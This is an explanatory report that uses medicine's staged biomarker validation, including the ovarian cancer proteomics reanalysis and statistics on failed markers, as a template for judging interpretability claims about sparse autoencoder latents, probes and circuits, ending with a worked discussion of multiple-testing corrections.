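# Biomarker validation standards as a template for validating interpretability feature claims

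## What are a biomarker and a feature claim, and how does medicine validate the first?

A biomarker is a measured characteristic that indicates a biological state, a disease or a response to treatment. One example is prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate makes. A little of it passes into the blood, and the blood level tends to rise in men with prostate cancer. Doctors have adopted few of the thousands of biomarkers that researchers have proposed. Medicine has developed a staged procedure for deciding which candidates doctors should use.

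Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside artificial neural networks, make claims of a similar form. They measure something inside a network and report that it marks a property of the text the network is processing, or a behaviour such as refusing a request. In both fields, somebody notices that a measurement is associated with a condition, and somebody else later wants to rely on it. Medicine uses its validation stages to decide when an observed association can be relied on.

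### The uses of a biomarker

A diagnostic biomarker helps identify who has a disease now. Doctors use PSA this way when they order a biopsy because a patient's level is high. A prognostic biomarker indicates how a disease is likely to develop in someone who already has it. Among men with diagnosed prostate cancer, a higher PSA goes with a higher risk that the cancer will return after treatment. A predictive biomarker identifies the patients whom a particular treatment will help. The drug trastuzumab works against breast cancers with an excess of the protein HER2, so oncologists test for HER2 before prescribing it. Researchers use a surrogate endpoint to judge a treatment in place of the outcome that matters. Trials of HIV drugs measure the amount of virus in the blood because waiting for illness or death would take years.

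A biomarker that works for one of these uses may not work for another. The forum post *Analytical Validation of Biomarkers is Not the Full Story* gives the example of HDL cholesterol, which is good for estimating a person's risk of heart disease but poor for judging whether a treatment has improved cardiovascular health.

### Activations, features, latents, probes and circuits

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, the model has a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per token at each layer. Researchers treat each list as a point in a 768-dimensional space and look for directions in that space that correspond to something a person can name.

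Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers speak of features rather than single neurons. A feature is a property of the input or the computation that a researcher claims the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define a feature more strictly, as a geometric structure whose activation both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Under that definition, researchers can't call a direction a feature until an intervention has shown its effect. The looser definition treats the causal effect as a separate claim, which makes it easier to see what each kind of test adds.

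A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding candidate features without deciding beforehand what they should be. The idea behind it is that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, as long as each one is active only rarely. An SAE is a small two-layer network. Its first layer turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, most of them zero. Its second layer rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

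x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

In the common version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …). The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises total activity, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Each numbered unit, together with its direction, is called a latent.

This procedure produces unlabelled latents. A person or another language model then labels each one, usually by reading the passages on which it is most active. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain that many researchers prefer the word "latent" because "feature" already has several meanings. They treat any such label as a hypothesis until someone has tested it, so a latent is a candidate feature. The reconstruction also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting an SAE with 16 million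 latents into GPT-4 reduced the model's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Probing reverses the order of work. The researcher starts with a property, collects examples with and without it, and trains a small classifier to detect the property from the activations. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to recover sentence length, syntactic categories and many other properties from the layers of language models.

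A circuit is a part of a network that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour. For example, given a sentence such as "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul gave a book to", GPT-2 small continues with "Anna". Researchers have traced this much-studied behaviour to a small group of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Researchers find circuits by intervening on the network's activations. Ablation deletes a component's activations, steering adds a direction to them, and activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. If copying activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" changes the answer from Paris to Rome, those activations carried whatever distinguishes the two answers.

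### Four kinds of feature claim

A feature claim is a claim that a feature, latent, probe or circuit tracks, produces or usefully predicts something about a network. There are at least four kinds of feature claim, and evidence for one kind may not support another.

The weakest feature claim is that a property is decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the activations better than chance on examples outside its training data. This shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites models that encode linguistic properties their task does not require. It describes the same gap in human vision, where experimenters can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

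A claim that "this latent means X" goes further, implying that the latent is active when X is present and inactive when X is absent, and that X describes it better than the alternatives. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, part of a website that sets out a framework for judging claims about circuits, gives the example of a latent in GPT-2 small that appears to represent nouns. The latent points in nearly the same direction as a probe for nouns, its most active passages consist mostly of nouns, and its activity rises with the model's confidence on grammatical tasks. But nobody in the example has intervened on it, and it might track something that correlates with being a noun, such as word frequency. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* raises the further possibility that the latent is a property of the SAE and not of the network.

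The claim "this component causes Y" requires an intervention, and even then it can be broader than the result supports, because ablating a component may change the behaviour without revealing what the component does. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. When experimenters suddenly silence one song region of the brain, singing stops at once, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits further downstream. Ablations in neural networks can be similarly hard to interpret, since later components can partly compensate for an ablated attention head. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) concludes that researchers should run matched interventions before giving a head a semantic role, even if the head matters to the behaviour, carries decodable information and passes an ablation test.

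The last claim is "this probe is fit for use Z", where Z might be flagging replies for a human to check. The evidence must include error rates under the conditions of use, the consequences of each kind of error, and what would happen without the probe, but it may not need to show causation.

A latent can be selective for a name and have some causal effect on the model's answer without being necessary for a correct one. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 small while the model completed sentences like the one about Anna and Paul. Some latents were highly selective for a single name, with activity 30 to 50 units higher when that name was the right answer. Yet ablating one of these latents cut the model's preference for the right name by only 0.7, against a normal margin of about 3.7, and with fifteen ablated at once the model still answered 98% of prompts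 correctly. Patching a single attention head in layer 9 was enough to restore the whole preference.

Munigety also tried using the latents to monitor for errors. If a missed error costs $50, a false alarm costs $0.42 and the error rate is 2%, the monitor reduces the expected cost per 1,000 queries from $1,000 to $8.96. All three inputs are assumptions, so this doesn't prove that such a monitor would save money in practice. A claim of fitness has to state the costs and the error rate, because the best monitor depends on them.

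### The five phases of biomarker development

The standard account of biomarker validation comes from cancer screening. In *Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer*, Pepe, Etzioni and colleagues (2001) divided the work into five phases, modelled on the phases of drug development. They wrote with the needs of the US National Cancer Institute's Early Detection Research Network (EDRN) in mind. Evidence grows stronger from phase to phase, and researchers generally need the results of one phase to design the next.

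In Phase 1, the exploratory phase, researchers compare tumour tissue with other tissue to find and rank candidate biomarkers, sometimes measuring thousands of genes or proteins at once. Some candidates will separate the two kinds of tissue by chance, so Pepe and colleagues advise a confirmatory study on new specimens within the same phase. That study might use a different measurement, such as protein levels if the team began with messenger RNA.

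In phase 2, developers turn the candidate into a clinical assay. Taking tissue from an organ is too invasive for screening healthy people, so they need a test on something easy to collect, such as blood. They mainly aim to estimate the test's sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. Ideally, researchers set the minimum acceptable values before they look at the data. They also check that repeated assays agree within and between laboratories, and that the same patients have high readings in both tissue and blood. But everyone with cancer in a phase 2 study already has a diagnosis, so success does not show that the test can find cancer early.

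In Phase 3, researchers address that gap by testing stored blood that people gave while apparently healthy, and comparing those who later developed cancer with those who did not. Pepe and colleagues did this for PSA. At a threshold where 5% of men without cancer tested positive, the test detected roughly 80% of cases at diagnosis, 60% two years earlier and 40% four years earlier. The second aim of Phase 3 is to define what will count as a positive result from then on.

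Phase 4, prospective screening, is the first phase in which the test guides what happens to living people. Doctors screen a relevant population and follow up positive results with a definitive diagnosis to learn how many cancers the test detects and how many healthy people undergo needless work-up. Such a study cannot measure the test's sensitivity, because doctors cannot ethically take biopsies from people who tested negative, so missed cancers stay uncounted. Samples must also be large. EDRN's *Five-Phase Approach and Prospective specimen collection, Retrospective Blinded Evaluation Study Design* calculates that, for colorectal cancer, with an incidence of about 0.5%, a study must enrol 20,000 people to obtain 100 cancers.

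Phase 5, cancer control, measures whether screening reduces deaths from the cancer. A test that finds cancer early may still not help patients, for example because treatment of the early tumours does not work, or because many of them would never have caused harm. The ideal study is a randomised trial that compares mortality in screened and unscreened groups. To detect a 20% reduction in deaths from the cancer with 80% power, researchers would have to observe about 650 deaths, and few groups had run such trials by 2001. PSA had respectable phase 3 figures and doctors already used it for screening, yet Pepe and colleagues named prostate cancer as a case where firm evidence of net benefit was missing.

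Pepe and colleagues offered the scheme as guidance. A marker may enter at phase 2 or skip a phase, and researchers may return to an early phase because of a result in a later one. EDRN reports that biomarker researchers have widely accepted the scheme.

Two other vocabularies correspond roughly to the five phases. One describes a shorter sequence of discovery, verification (re-measuring a short list of candidates with a second, more targeted method), testing in independent cohorts, and clinical utility. The other distinguishes three properties of a test. Analytical validity is whether the measurement is repeatable and measures what its developers say it measures. Clinical validity is how the measurement relates to the disease. Utility is whether acting on the marker gives better outcomes than not having it.

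| Phase | Step in the shorter chain | Property mainly at issue |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploratory | Discovery, with verification beginning in the confirmatory study | First signs of clinical validity |
| 2. Clinical assay | Verification | Analytical validity, and clinical validity in diagnosed patients |
| 3. Retrospective longitudinal | Independent cohorts | Clinical validity before diagnosis |
| 4. Prospective screening | Independent cohorts, in the intended population | Clinical validity in practice, with early signs of utility |
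| 5. Cancer control | Clinical utility | Utility |

The shorter chain and the five phases match least well on independent cohorts. The shorter chain includes external validation as a separate step, in which researchers test an unchanged marker on data from a different source. In the five phases, each new study uses new specimens but also addresses a different question.

### Context of use

Regulators consider a biomarker valid only for a particular context of use, meaning a stated decision, population and set of conditions. For example, the same PSA assay has one context of use in screening men without symptoms, where a high level may lead to a biopsy. It has another after surgery to remove the prostate, when the level should be close to zero and a rise suggests that the cancer has returned. The two uses need different thresholds, and evidence that the assay works for one does little to show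 that it works for the other.

At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Regulatory Decision Making* (2023), Chris Leptak of the consultancy Greenleaf Health advised developers always to link a biomarker to its measurement method and context of use. Leptak also warned that a biomarker fit for one study is not necessarily fit for another. Terina Martinez of the Critical Path Institute, a non-profit that helps develop tools for drug research, added that the burden of proof rises as a biomarker moves towards regulatory acceptance, and that developers should revisit the context of use as data come in.

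Claims about probes also have contexts of use, though researchers do not always state them. A probe for false answers might be used to flag suspicious replies for human review or to block them outright. A false alarm would take a few minutes of a reviewer's time in the first use, but would withhold a legitimate answer in the second. The population also matters, because a probe trained on short factual questions may be used on long conversations after deployment.

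### What interpretability has already borrowed

Several groups have borrowed standards of evidence from older fields. Hu and colleagues take from neuroscience the distinction between information an experimenter can decode and information the system uses. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) draws on philosophy of science for its conditions on a valid explanation, including that it must be falsifiable and trace a causal chain from cause to behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) draws on causal inference. Its pilot study uses Judea Pearl's ladder, which ranks evidence from association through intervention to counterfactuals, to compare the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the strength of the methods behind them.

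Interpretability researchers have also borrowed from medicine and biology. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites two precedents for shared guidelines: GRADE, a system for grading the certainty of medical evidence, and MIAME, a minimum standard for reporting experiments that measure many genes at once. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* combines pre-registered predictions, blind tests on held-out models and dose-response analysis. Other researchers have adopted knockoffs, which are decoy variables used in genomics to help limit false findings, and the lesson of a neuroimaging study in which a dead salmon's brain scan appeared to show activity.

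The Mechanistic Validity site borrows most broadly, pairing five types of validity with toolkits from several disciplines. Its tiers of evidence are partly based on GRADE and Austin Bradford Hill's 1965 criteria for causation in epidemiology. It takes the dose-response curve from pharmacology, so that researchers would vary the strength of an intervention and plot the effect instead of reporting a single ablation. The site's *Measurement Theory* compares checking an interpretability method with validating an assay before anyone interprets its results, which is close to what medicine means by analytical validity.

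Munigety's method most resembles the phases of Pepe and colleagues in outline. It also has five stages: probe design, feature extraction, causal validation, robustness testing and deployment. However, Munigety builds these stages from interpretability techniques and includes a separate stage for causal testing. Pepe and colleagues have no such stage because a screening marker does not have to cause the cancer it helps detect.

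No published work appears to compare each phase of biomarker development with feature claims, so the mapping that follows is this report's own reasoning.

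## Why did so many published biomarkers fail?

A group at Imperial College London has counted how many published candidates for two kinds of cancer marker reach patients. *An original study assessing biomarker success rate in breast cancer recurrence biomarker research* (Savva, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,437 markers for predicting whether breast cancer will come back. Guidelines or regulators recommended 23 of them, or 0.94%. Leaving out markers first studied from 2017 onwards, which had had little time to win approval, raises the share only to 1.42%. *Assessing the translation of diagnostic colorectal cancer biomarkers from bench to bedside* (Baggaley, Kabbani and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,910 markers for diagnosing colorectal cancer and four approved tests, or 0.14%.

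These counts reveal little about why the markers stalled. Of the stalled markers, 77% in the breast cancer review and 84% in the colorectal review had appeared in a single publication. Some of them may have been valid, but nobody published a second study to check. The causes of failure are easier to see in markers that other researchers retested.

### The most cited associations

Ioannidis and Panagiotou (2011), in *Comparison of Effect Sizes Associated With Biomarkers*, searched 24 leading journals for articles that had more than 400 citations and gave a relative risk for a biomarker in the abstract. A relative risk compares how often a disease occurs in people with and without the marker, so 1 means no association and 2 means double the risk. Of 14,025 articles, 100 original studies met these conditions. For 35 of these, they also found a meta-analysis, which pools all the available studies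 of one question, on the same marker and outcome. They then compared the estimate in the highly cited study with the pooled estimate and with the estimate from the largest single study in the pool.

The highly cited study gave a stronger association than the largest study in 30 of the 35 cases, and in three of the other five it was itself the largest study. It gave a stronger association than the meta-analysis in 29 cases. Only 15 of the 35 associations were nominally significant in the largest studies, meaning they passed the usual 5% threshold without correction for the number of associations tested. Seven of those 15 had a relative risk above 1.37.

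| Association | People in the cited study | Cited study | Largest study | Meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRCA1 mutation and colon cancer | 1,327 | 4.11 | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| High homocysteine and vascular disease | 150 | 27.7 | 1.29 | 1.58 |
| Growth factor IGF-1 and prostate cancer | 304 | 1.80 | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| Prothrombin gene variant and venous thrombosis | 900 | 2.76 | 3.45 | 3.17 |

The last row shows one of the exceptions, a strong association that later studies confirmed. The homocysteine estimate came from only 150 people, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 3.2 to 240.

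Small studies produce widely varying estimates, and Ioannidis and Panagiotou suggest that journals and citing authors then favour the striking ones. The highly cited studies had a median of 518 participants and 645 citations. The largest studies for the same associations had a median of 1,820 participants but only 79 citations, excluding from the citation count the three that were also the highly cited studies. Early enthusiasm doesn't fully explain this, because 17 of the 35 highly cited studies appeared more than two years after research on the association began.

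Most of these associations were probably real but weak. 32 of the 35 were still nominally significant in the meta-analyses, though the pooled estimates may themselves be too high, since they usually include the highly cited study and miss some unpublished negative results. A weak association is of little use to a doctor. If 10% of people without a marker develop a disease, a relative risk of 1.37 means that 13.7% of people with the marker develop it. Ioannidis and Panagiotou chose highly cited studies, and extreme results attract citations, so their figure of 30 out of 35 doesn't estimate how often ordinary biomarker papers report inflated effects.

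### The ovarian cancer blood test

In 2002, researchers from the US Food and Drug Administration, the National Cancer Institute and several other institutions reported a blood test that detected ovarian cancer almost perfectly. More than 80% of patients were diagnosed at a late stage, when about 35% survive for five years, compared with more than 90% of patients with stage I cancer. The best existing marker, a protein called CA125, is raised in only 50–60% of stage I cases.

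Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues (2002), in *Use of proteomic patterns in serum to identify ovarian cancer*, looked for a pattern across the many small proteins in blood serum instead of a single protein. They put each sample on a chip coated to bind certain proteins. A laser then released the proteins as charged particles, and an electric field drove them down a tube. Lighter particles reach the detector sooner, so the arrival time gives the ratio of mass to charge, written m/z. Each sample produced a spectrum, a list of signal intensities at about 15,200 m/z values.

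The team trained their method on spectra from 50 women with ovarian cancer and 50 without. Their genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, started with random sets of 5 to 20 m/z values. It scored each set by how well the intensities at those values sorted the women into cancer and non-cancer clusters, then recombined the best sets and repeated the process. The winning set had five values and separated the training samples completely, although nobody knew which proteins those values represented.

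Petricoin and colleagues then applied the pattern to 116 new samples, with the diagnoses hidden from the people running the machine. The pattern flagged all 50 cancers, including 18 at stage I (100% sensitivity), and cleared 63 of the 66 women without cancer (95% specificity). They concluded that the results justified a trial in the general population, but noted that only about 1 in 2,500 of the women likely to be screened would have the disease. At 95% specificity, screening them would produce more than 100 false alarms for every cancer found.

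The study had several strengths. The training and test samples came from different women, the operators did not know the diagnoses, and the article stated that cancer and control samples had shared chips. The group also put its spectra online and later added two more datasets, which let outsiders check the work.

### What the reanalysis found

*Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum* (Baggerly, Morris and Coombes, 2004) compared the three datasets. Dataset 1 contained the 216 spectra from the original study. Dataset 2 came from the same blood samples, run on a different type of chip. Dataset 3 also used the second type of chip, but with new samples from 162 women with cancer and 91 without.

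Baggerly and colleagues found signs that the laboratory had changed its procedure partway through the first experiment. The test set included 17 women with benign conditions such as fibroids and sinusitis. The original pattern placed 16 of them in neither the cancer nor the healthy cluster, and Petricoin and colleagues counted these as correct because the women did not have cancer. When Baggerly and colleagues plotted all the spectra side by side, the benign samples looked unlike the rest of dataset 1 but very like the spectra in dataset 2, where the same women's samples did not stand out. The algorithm had probably detected a change of chip or another change to the equipment. Leaving these women out barely changes the specificity, since the pattern correctly classified 46 of the other 49 women without cancer. But the change of procedure is hard to reconcile with the statement that the laboratory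 had run all the samples intermingled.

Patterns from one dataset also failed on another. Baggerly and colleagues applied the five m/z values the original group had reported for dataset 2 to dataset 3, and they did not separate cancers from controls. The most useful single value reported for dataset 3 classified 238 of its 253 samples correctly but showed no clear separation in dataset 2. The m/z values of matching peaks differed by more than 1% between the two datasets, although the method had a stated accuracy of 0.1%. Correcting for this shift did not make the patterns work.

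Baggerly and colleagues then found that readings at m/z 2.79 and 245.2 alone were enough to tell every cancer in dataset 3 from every control. The instrument records mostly noise in that part of the spectrum. Even a small product of metabolism weighs about as much as an amino acid, far too much to produce a signal at 2.79. Noise should not differ between patients and healthy women, so the laboratory had probably handled the two groups differently.

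The original group disputed this in a 2004 commentary, saying they had placed cases and controls at random on each chip and calibrated the instrument before every analysis. They warned against reading much into values so far below the calibrated range, and suggested that the signal there might come from small molecules that biologists did not yet understand. They also pointed to another team's finding that 18 m/z values chosen on dataset 2 separated dataset 3 perfectly. In *Importance of Communication Between Producers and Consumers of Publicly Available Experimental Data* (2005), Liotta, Lowenthal and colleagues added that outside analysts could have avoided "inappropriate conclusions" by talking to the people who produced the data, but acknowledged that the field still lacked a common platform and standard procedures.

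*Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* (Baggerly, Coombes and Morris, 2007) answered each of these points. By December 2004, the original group had stated on its website that it had not randomised the samples in dataset 3. The perfect result with 18 values was not evidence of biology, because 18 values picked at random did almost as well on that dataset. For 13 of the 18, the difference between cancer patients and healthy women reversed between datasets 2 and 3. Baggerly and colleagues agreed that nobody should base a diagnosis on readings outside the calibrated range, but they had used those readings as a check, expecting to find no difference there.

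A newer instrument did not solve the problem. The original group's follow-up study, *High-resolution serum proteomic features for ovarian cancer detection* (Conrads, Fusaro and colleagues, 2004), used a machine that could distinguish masses more finely. According to Baggerly and colleagues, the laboratory had run all the control samples before the cancer samples, and a breakdown had mainly affected the later samples. The original group replied that it had planned this order and had never claimed to randomise the samples in that study.

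The critics made the stronger case about dataset 3 and the follow-up, but their case against the original 2002 result is less complete. Baggerly and colleagues could not rerun the original analysis because the spectra the group had posted for dataset 1 had been irreversibly corrected, and they could not test its pattern on the later datasets because those used a different chip. Blood proteins may still carry some sign of ovarian cancer. But nobody can separate the effects of disease and handling in data collected this way, so the near-perfect accuracy is not good evidence of a working test.

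### How processing can imitate disease

A batch effect is a difference between groups of samples that arises because a laboratory processed them at different times, in different places or in different ways. Suppose a laboratory runs its control samples on Monday and its cancer samples on Thursday, and the detector loses a little sensitivity in between. Many of the 15,200 intensities will be slightly lower in the cancer group. An algorithm searching for any difference between the groups will find this drift and may select it over a fainter biological signal.

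Testing on held-out samples does not solve this problem. If the researchers randomly divide the spectra into a training half and a test half, the cancer samples in both halves still come from Thursday, so the pattern passes the test even if nobody in the laboratory knows the diagnoses. A held-out test can expose a pattern that arose by luck in the training samples, but not a difference that runs through the whole dataset.

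Baggerly and colleagues recommend randomising the order of samples, so that drift affects both groups equally, and keeping everyone who handles a sample unaware of the diagnosis, from the nurse who draws the blood to the technician at the machine. After any change of procedure, they advise running the same samples under the old and new procedures to check that the classifications agree. They also favour identifying the proteins behind a pattern. Other laboratories could then measure those proteins with a different technology, whereas the only support for a test based on unidentified proteins is that its results are consistent.

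Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake. Suppose someone trains a probe to detect truth, using true sentences from an encyclopedia and false sentences written by volunteers. The probe could learn the difference in writing style instead and still score well on held-out sentences from the same two sources.

### True discoveries that are not useful

False discoveries may be only a minority of the failures. In *The failure of protein cancer biomarkers to reach the clinic*, Diamandis (2012) examined why very few new blood markers for cancer, if any, had entered medical practice in 30 years. He divides the failures into three classes. The first is fraud, which he considers very rare despite some highly publicised cases. The second is false discovery, where a marker looks promising but other researchers cannot reproduce its performance, often because of poor sample handling, biased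 design or overfitting (fitting a rule to accidents of the training data). The third, which he considers the largest, consists of true discoveries that researchers confirm repeatedly but that do not help doctors treat patients.

One of Diamandis's examples is a pair of proteins, uPA and PAI-1, that indicate how a breast cancer is likely to develop. Many studies confirmed their value and good laboratory tests existed, yet few doctors used them, especially in North America. Using them could have spared some patients unnecessary treatment, but others would have missed treatment they needed, and doctors generally preferred to treat too many patients. Independent researchers also confirmed that the protein B7-H4 could help diagnose ovarian cancer, but found it no better than CA125, and the company that discovered it decided not to sell a test. Diamandis also lists markers that detect a relapse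 for which no effective treatment exists.

He argues that medical tests must meet a higher standard than drugs. Companies can market a drug that extends life by a few weeks, but a test that improves diagnosis by a similarly small amount will probably disappear. Some of these markers find a narrower use. The protein HE4 is no better than CA125 at diagnosing ovarian cancer, but in 2011 the FDA approved using the two together to assess whether a pelvic mass is malignant.

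Whether a marker has failed depends partly on the definition of success. Savva and colleagues include uPA and PAI-1 among their 23 successes because some guidelines recommend them, while Diamandis treats them as a failure because few doctors used them.

### Which kind of failure is most common?

Diamandis gives no count to support his claim that the third class is the largest, and the colorectal figures suggest that the claim is wrong for published markers as a whole. The class includes only markers with consistent results across studies. In the review by Baggaley and colleagues, only 457 of the 2,906 stalled markers had more than one publication, so most could not have qualified. His claim is more plausible for markers that other researchers have retested. The comparison by Ioannidis and Panagiotou partly supports it, because most of their 35 associations weakened but did not disappear.

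*Validation of the biomarker toolkit using diagnostic colorectal cancer biomarkers* (Baggaley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the Imperial College group, used a checklist of 125 attributes to score 291 studies of the four approved colorectal tests and 230 studies of six stalled markers. The stalled markers scored slightly higher on analytical validity, at 37.2% against 32.2%. The approved tests scored higher on clinical validity, at 27.2% against 17.9%, and much higher on clinical utility, at 74.6% against 20.2%. Approval tends to attract more utility studies, but the approved tests had already scored 42.1% on utility before approval.

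Diamandis's account would predict this pattern. However, the comparison covers only ten markers, and the researchers chose stalled markers with more than five publications, which excludes the large majority that nobody followed up. The checklist also records what studies report, and a well-reported study may still describe a poor test. Companies may pay for utility studies only when a marker already looks promising, in which case the lack of such studies would result from the marker's earlier weakness rather than explain why it stalled.

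Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Roadmap for Clinical Translation of Metabolic Biomarkers*, attribute more of the failures to bias and measurement. They reviewed markers based on metabolites, small molecules such as sugars and fats that the body makes and uses. Meals, medication, stress and the time of day can change metabolite levels as much as disease does. Some metabolites break down if a sample is left too long or thaws and refreezes. Statistical models with many inputs can then fit the peculiarities of one group of patients and lose accuracy in the next. Kim and colleagues say the first major loss of candidates occurs at analytical validation, when a signal that looked stable in one laboratory varies too much in others. They also describe accurate markers that don't improve medical decisions, so they differ from Diamandis mainly over how much each cause contributes.

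The difference may come partly from the kind of marker. Several of Diamandis's examples are single proteins that laboratories can measure well. Metabolite studies, like the ovarian test, start from thousands of signals, many of them unidentified. A sparse autoencoder also produces thousands or millions of unlabelled candidates. False discovery may therefore be a larger part of the problem for feature claims than Diamandis believes it is for blood proteins.

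### Does the attrition persist?

Recent reviews still describe a wide gap between discovery and use. Baggaley and colleagues note that regulators have approved two more colorectal tests, Shield and ColoSense, since 2022. Adding them to the original four raises the success rate to only about 0.2%. A 2026 review of urine tests for bladder and urinary tract cancers, *Research progress and clinical translation prospects of multiple urinary biomarkers*, describes tests with more than 90% sensitivity and specificity in carefully designed studies, but the main European and American guidelines still do not recommend them for routine use. The review attributes this partly to a lack of standard methods, study designs that compare known patients with known controls, and too little testing on outside data.

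Some markers found by large-scale searches have succeeded. Doctors use two gene-expression tests, Oncotype DX (21 genes) and MammaPrint (70 genes), to help decide which breast cancer patients should have chemotherapy after surgery, and large clinical trials support both. *Multi-omics strategies for biomarker discovery and application in personalized oncology* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes these tests but also reports that reproducibility and clinical validation remain major challenges.

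A low approval rate is also partly to be expected, because health services need only a few good tests for colorectal cancer. Most of the 2,910 candidates would have gone unused even if all of them had worked. More seriously, researchers rarely did the follow-up studies that would have identified the best ones. Baggaley and colleagues suggest that academic careers reward new discoveries more than large validation studies.

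### Separate causes of failure

The failed markers point to six causes, and a study that rules out one of them may leave the others untouched:

- A search through many candidates finds some associations by chance, and the most impressive estimates tend to be too high.
- The groups differ in something other than the disease, such as the day on which a laboratory processed their samples.
- The measurement changes between instruments or laboratories, or nobody knows what the signal represents.
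- The marker works in the patients whom researchers selected, but loses accuracy in the people for whom doctors want to use it.
- The marker is accurate but does not improve on existing tests or lead to a better decision.
- Nobody repeats the study, or its authors publish too little detail or data for others to check it.

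## How many features will a large search find by chance?

Chance findings are the easiest of these failures to estimate in advance. Suppose an SAE has 32,768 latents, 100 of which are related to a label, such as whether a film review is positive. A researcher who doesn't know which ones are related tests every latent and gets a p-value for each, which is the probability that an unrelated latent would show at least as strong an association by luck. By convention, a latent passes if its p-value is below 5%. If there are enough reviews to give each related latent an 80% chance of passing (80% power), about 80 of them will pass. But 5% of the 32,668 unrelated latents, or about 1,633, will pass as well, so about 95% of the latents that pass will be false findings.

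### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here 5% becomes 0.05 / 32,768, or about 0.0000015. Each unrelated latent then has a 0.0000015 chance of passing, so the chance that any of the 32,668 passes is at most 5%.

This correction also excludes most of the true findings. If a test has 80% power to detect an effect at the ordinary threshold, the effect is about 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. After the correction, a latent passes only if its estimated effect is at least 4.8 standard errors, and only about 2 of the 100 related latents will reach that.

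In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a procedure that tolerates some false findings but limits their share. It controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false findings among the findings reported. For a target of 10%, the researcher takes three steps:

1. Sort the 32,768 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each p-value a limit that depends on its rank: 0.10 / 32,768 for the smallest, twice that for the second, three times that for the third, and so on.
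3. Find the last p-value in the list that is within its limit, and report that latent along with every latent ranked above it.

The limits come from estimating what fraction of the reported latents are unrelated to the label. If all the latents were unrelated, about 32,768 × t of them would have p-values below t. So if k latents have p-values below t, the unrelated fraction of those k is at most about 32,768 × t / k. The procedure uses the largest t that keeps this estimate within 10%. In the example, it reports about nine latents, of which eight are related to the label.

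The table shows the expected results for the example and for the same search with four times as many reviews. The calculation assumes that the 100 real effects are equally strong and that the estimates follow a normal distribution.

| Rule | True findings | False findings | True, with four times the data | False, with four times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold, no correction | 80 | 1,633 | 100 | 1,633 |
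| Benjamini-Hochberg, 10% target | 8 | 1 | 98 | 11 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 2 | 0.05 | 79 | 0.05 |

More data make the corrections much cheaper, but they do nothing to reduce the false findings of an uncorrected search.

### Why the strongest candidates look too strong

Every estimated effect is the true effect plus some chance error. Researchers who keep only the largest estimates will mostly keep latents whose effects were overestimated. In the example, the related latents have true effects of 2.8 standard errors, and the Bonferroni threshold is 4.8. Any related latent that passes must therefore appear at least 1.7 times as strong as it is, and those that pass appear 1.85 times as strong on average. The 32,668 unrelated latents have no true effect, but the largest estimate among them will usually exceed 4 standard errors, well above the true effect of the related latents.

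The same mechanism can produce results like the inflated homocysteine estimate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) notes that if researchers scan many circuit components and report the best one, an ordinary confidence interval for that component is too optimistic.

Researchers can remove this inflation by choosing latents on one set of data and measuring their effects on another, as Pepe and colleagues advise for biomarkers in Phase 1. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) did this for a network trained on particle physics data, picking the most informative latents on a discovery set, then refitting and scoring probes on held-out events. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected latents with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on 7,063 prompts and made their estimates on another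 1,755. Separately, they found that a latent's selection score poorly predicts the effect of intervening on it. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023) reviewed the wider field in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* and found that researchers seldom discuss or apply this kind of validation.

### Knockoffs

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent or depend on each other in certain favourable ways. SAE latents may not meet this condition, because two latents that both respond to praise tend to pass or fail together. A stricter version works under any dependence, but for 32,768 tests it divides every limit by about 11.

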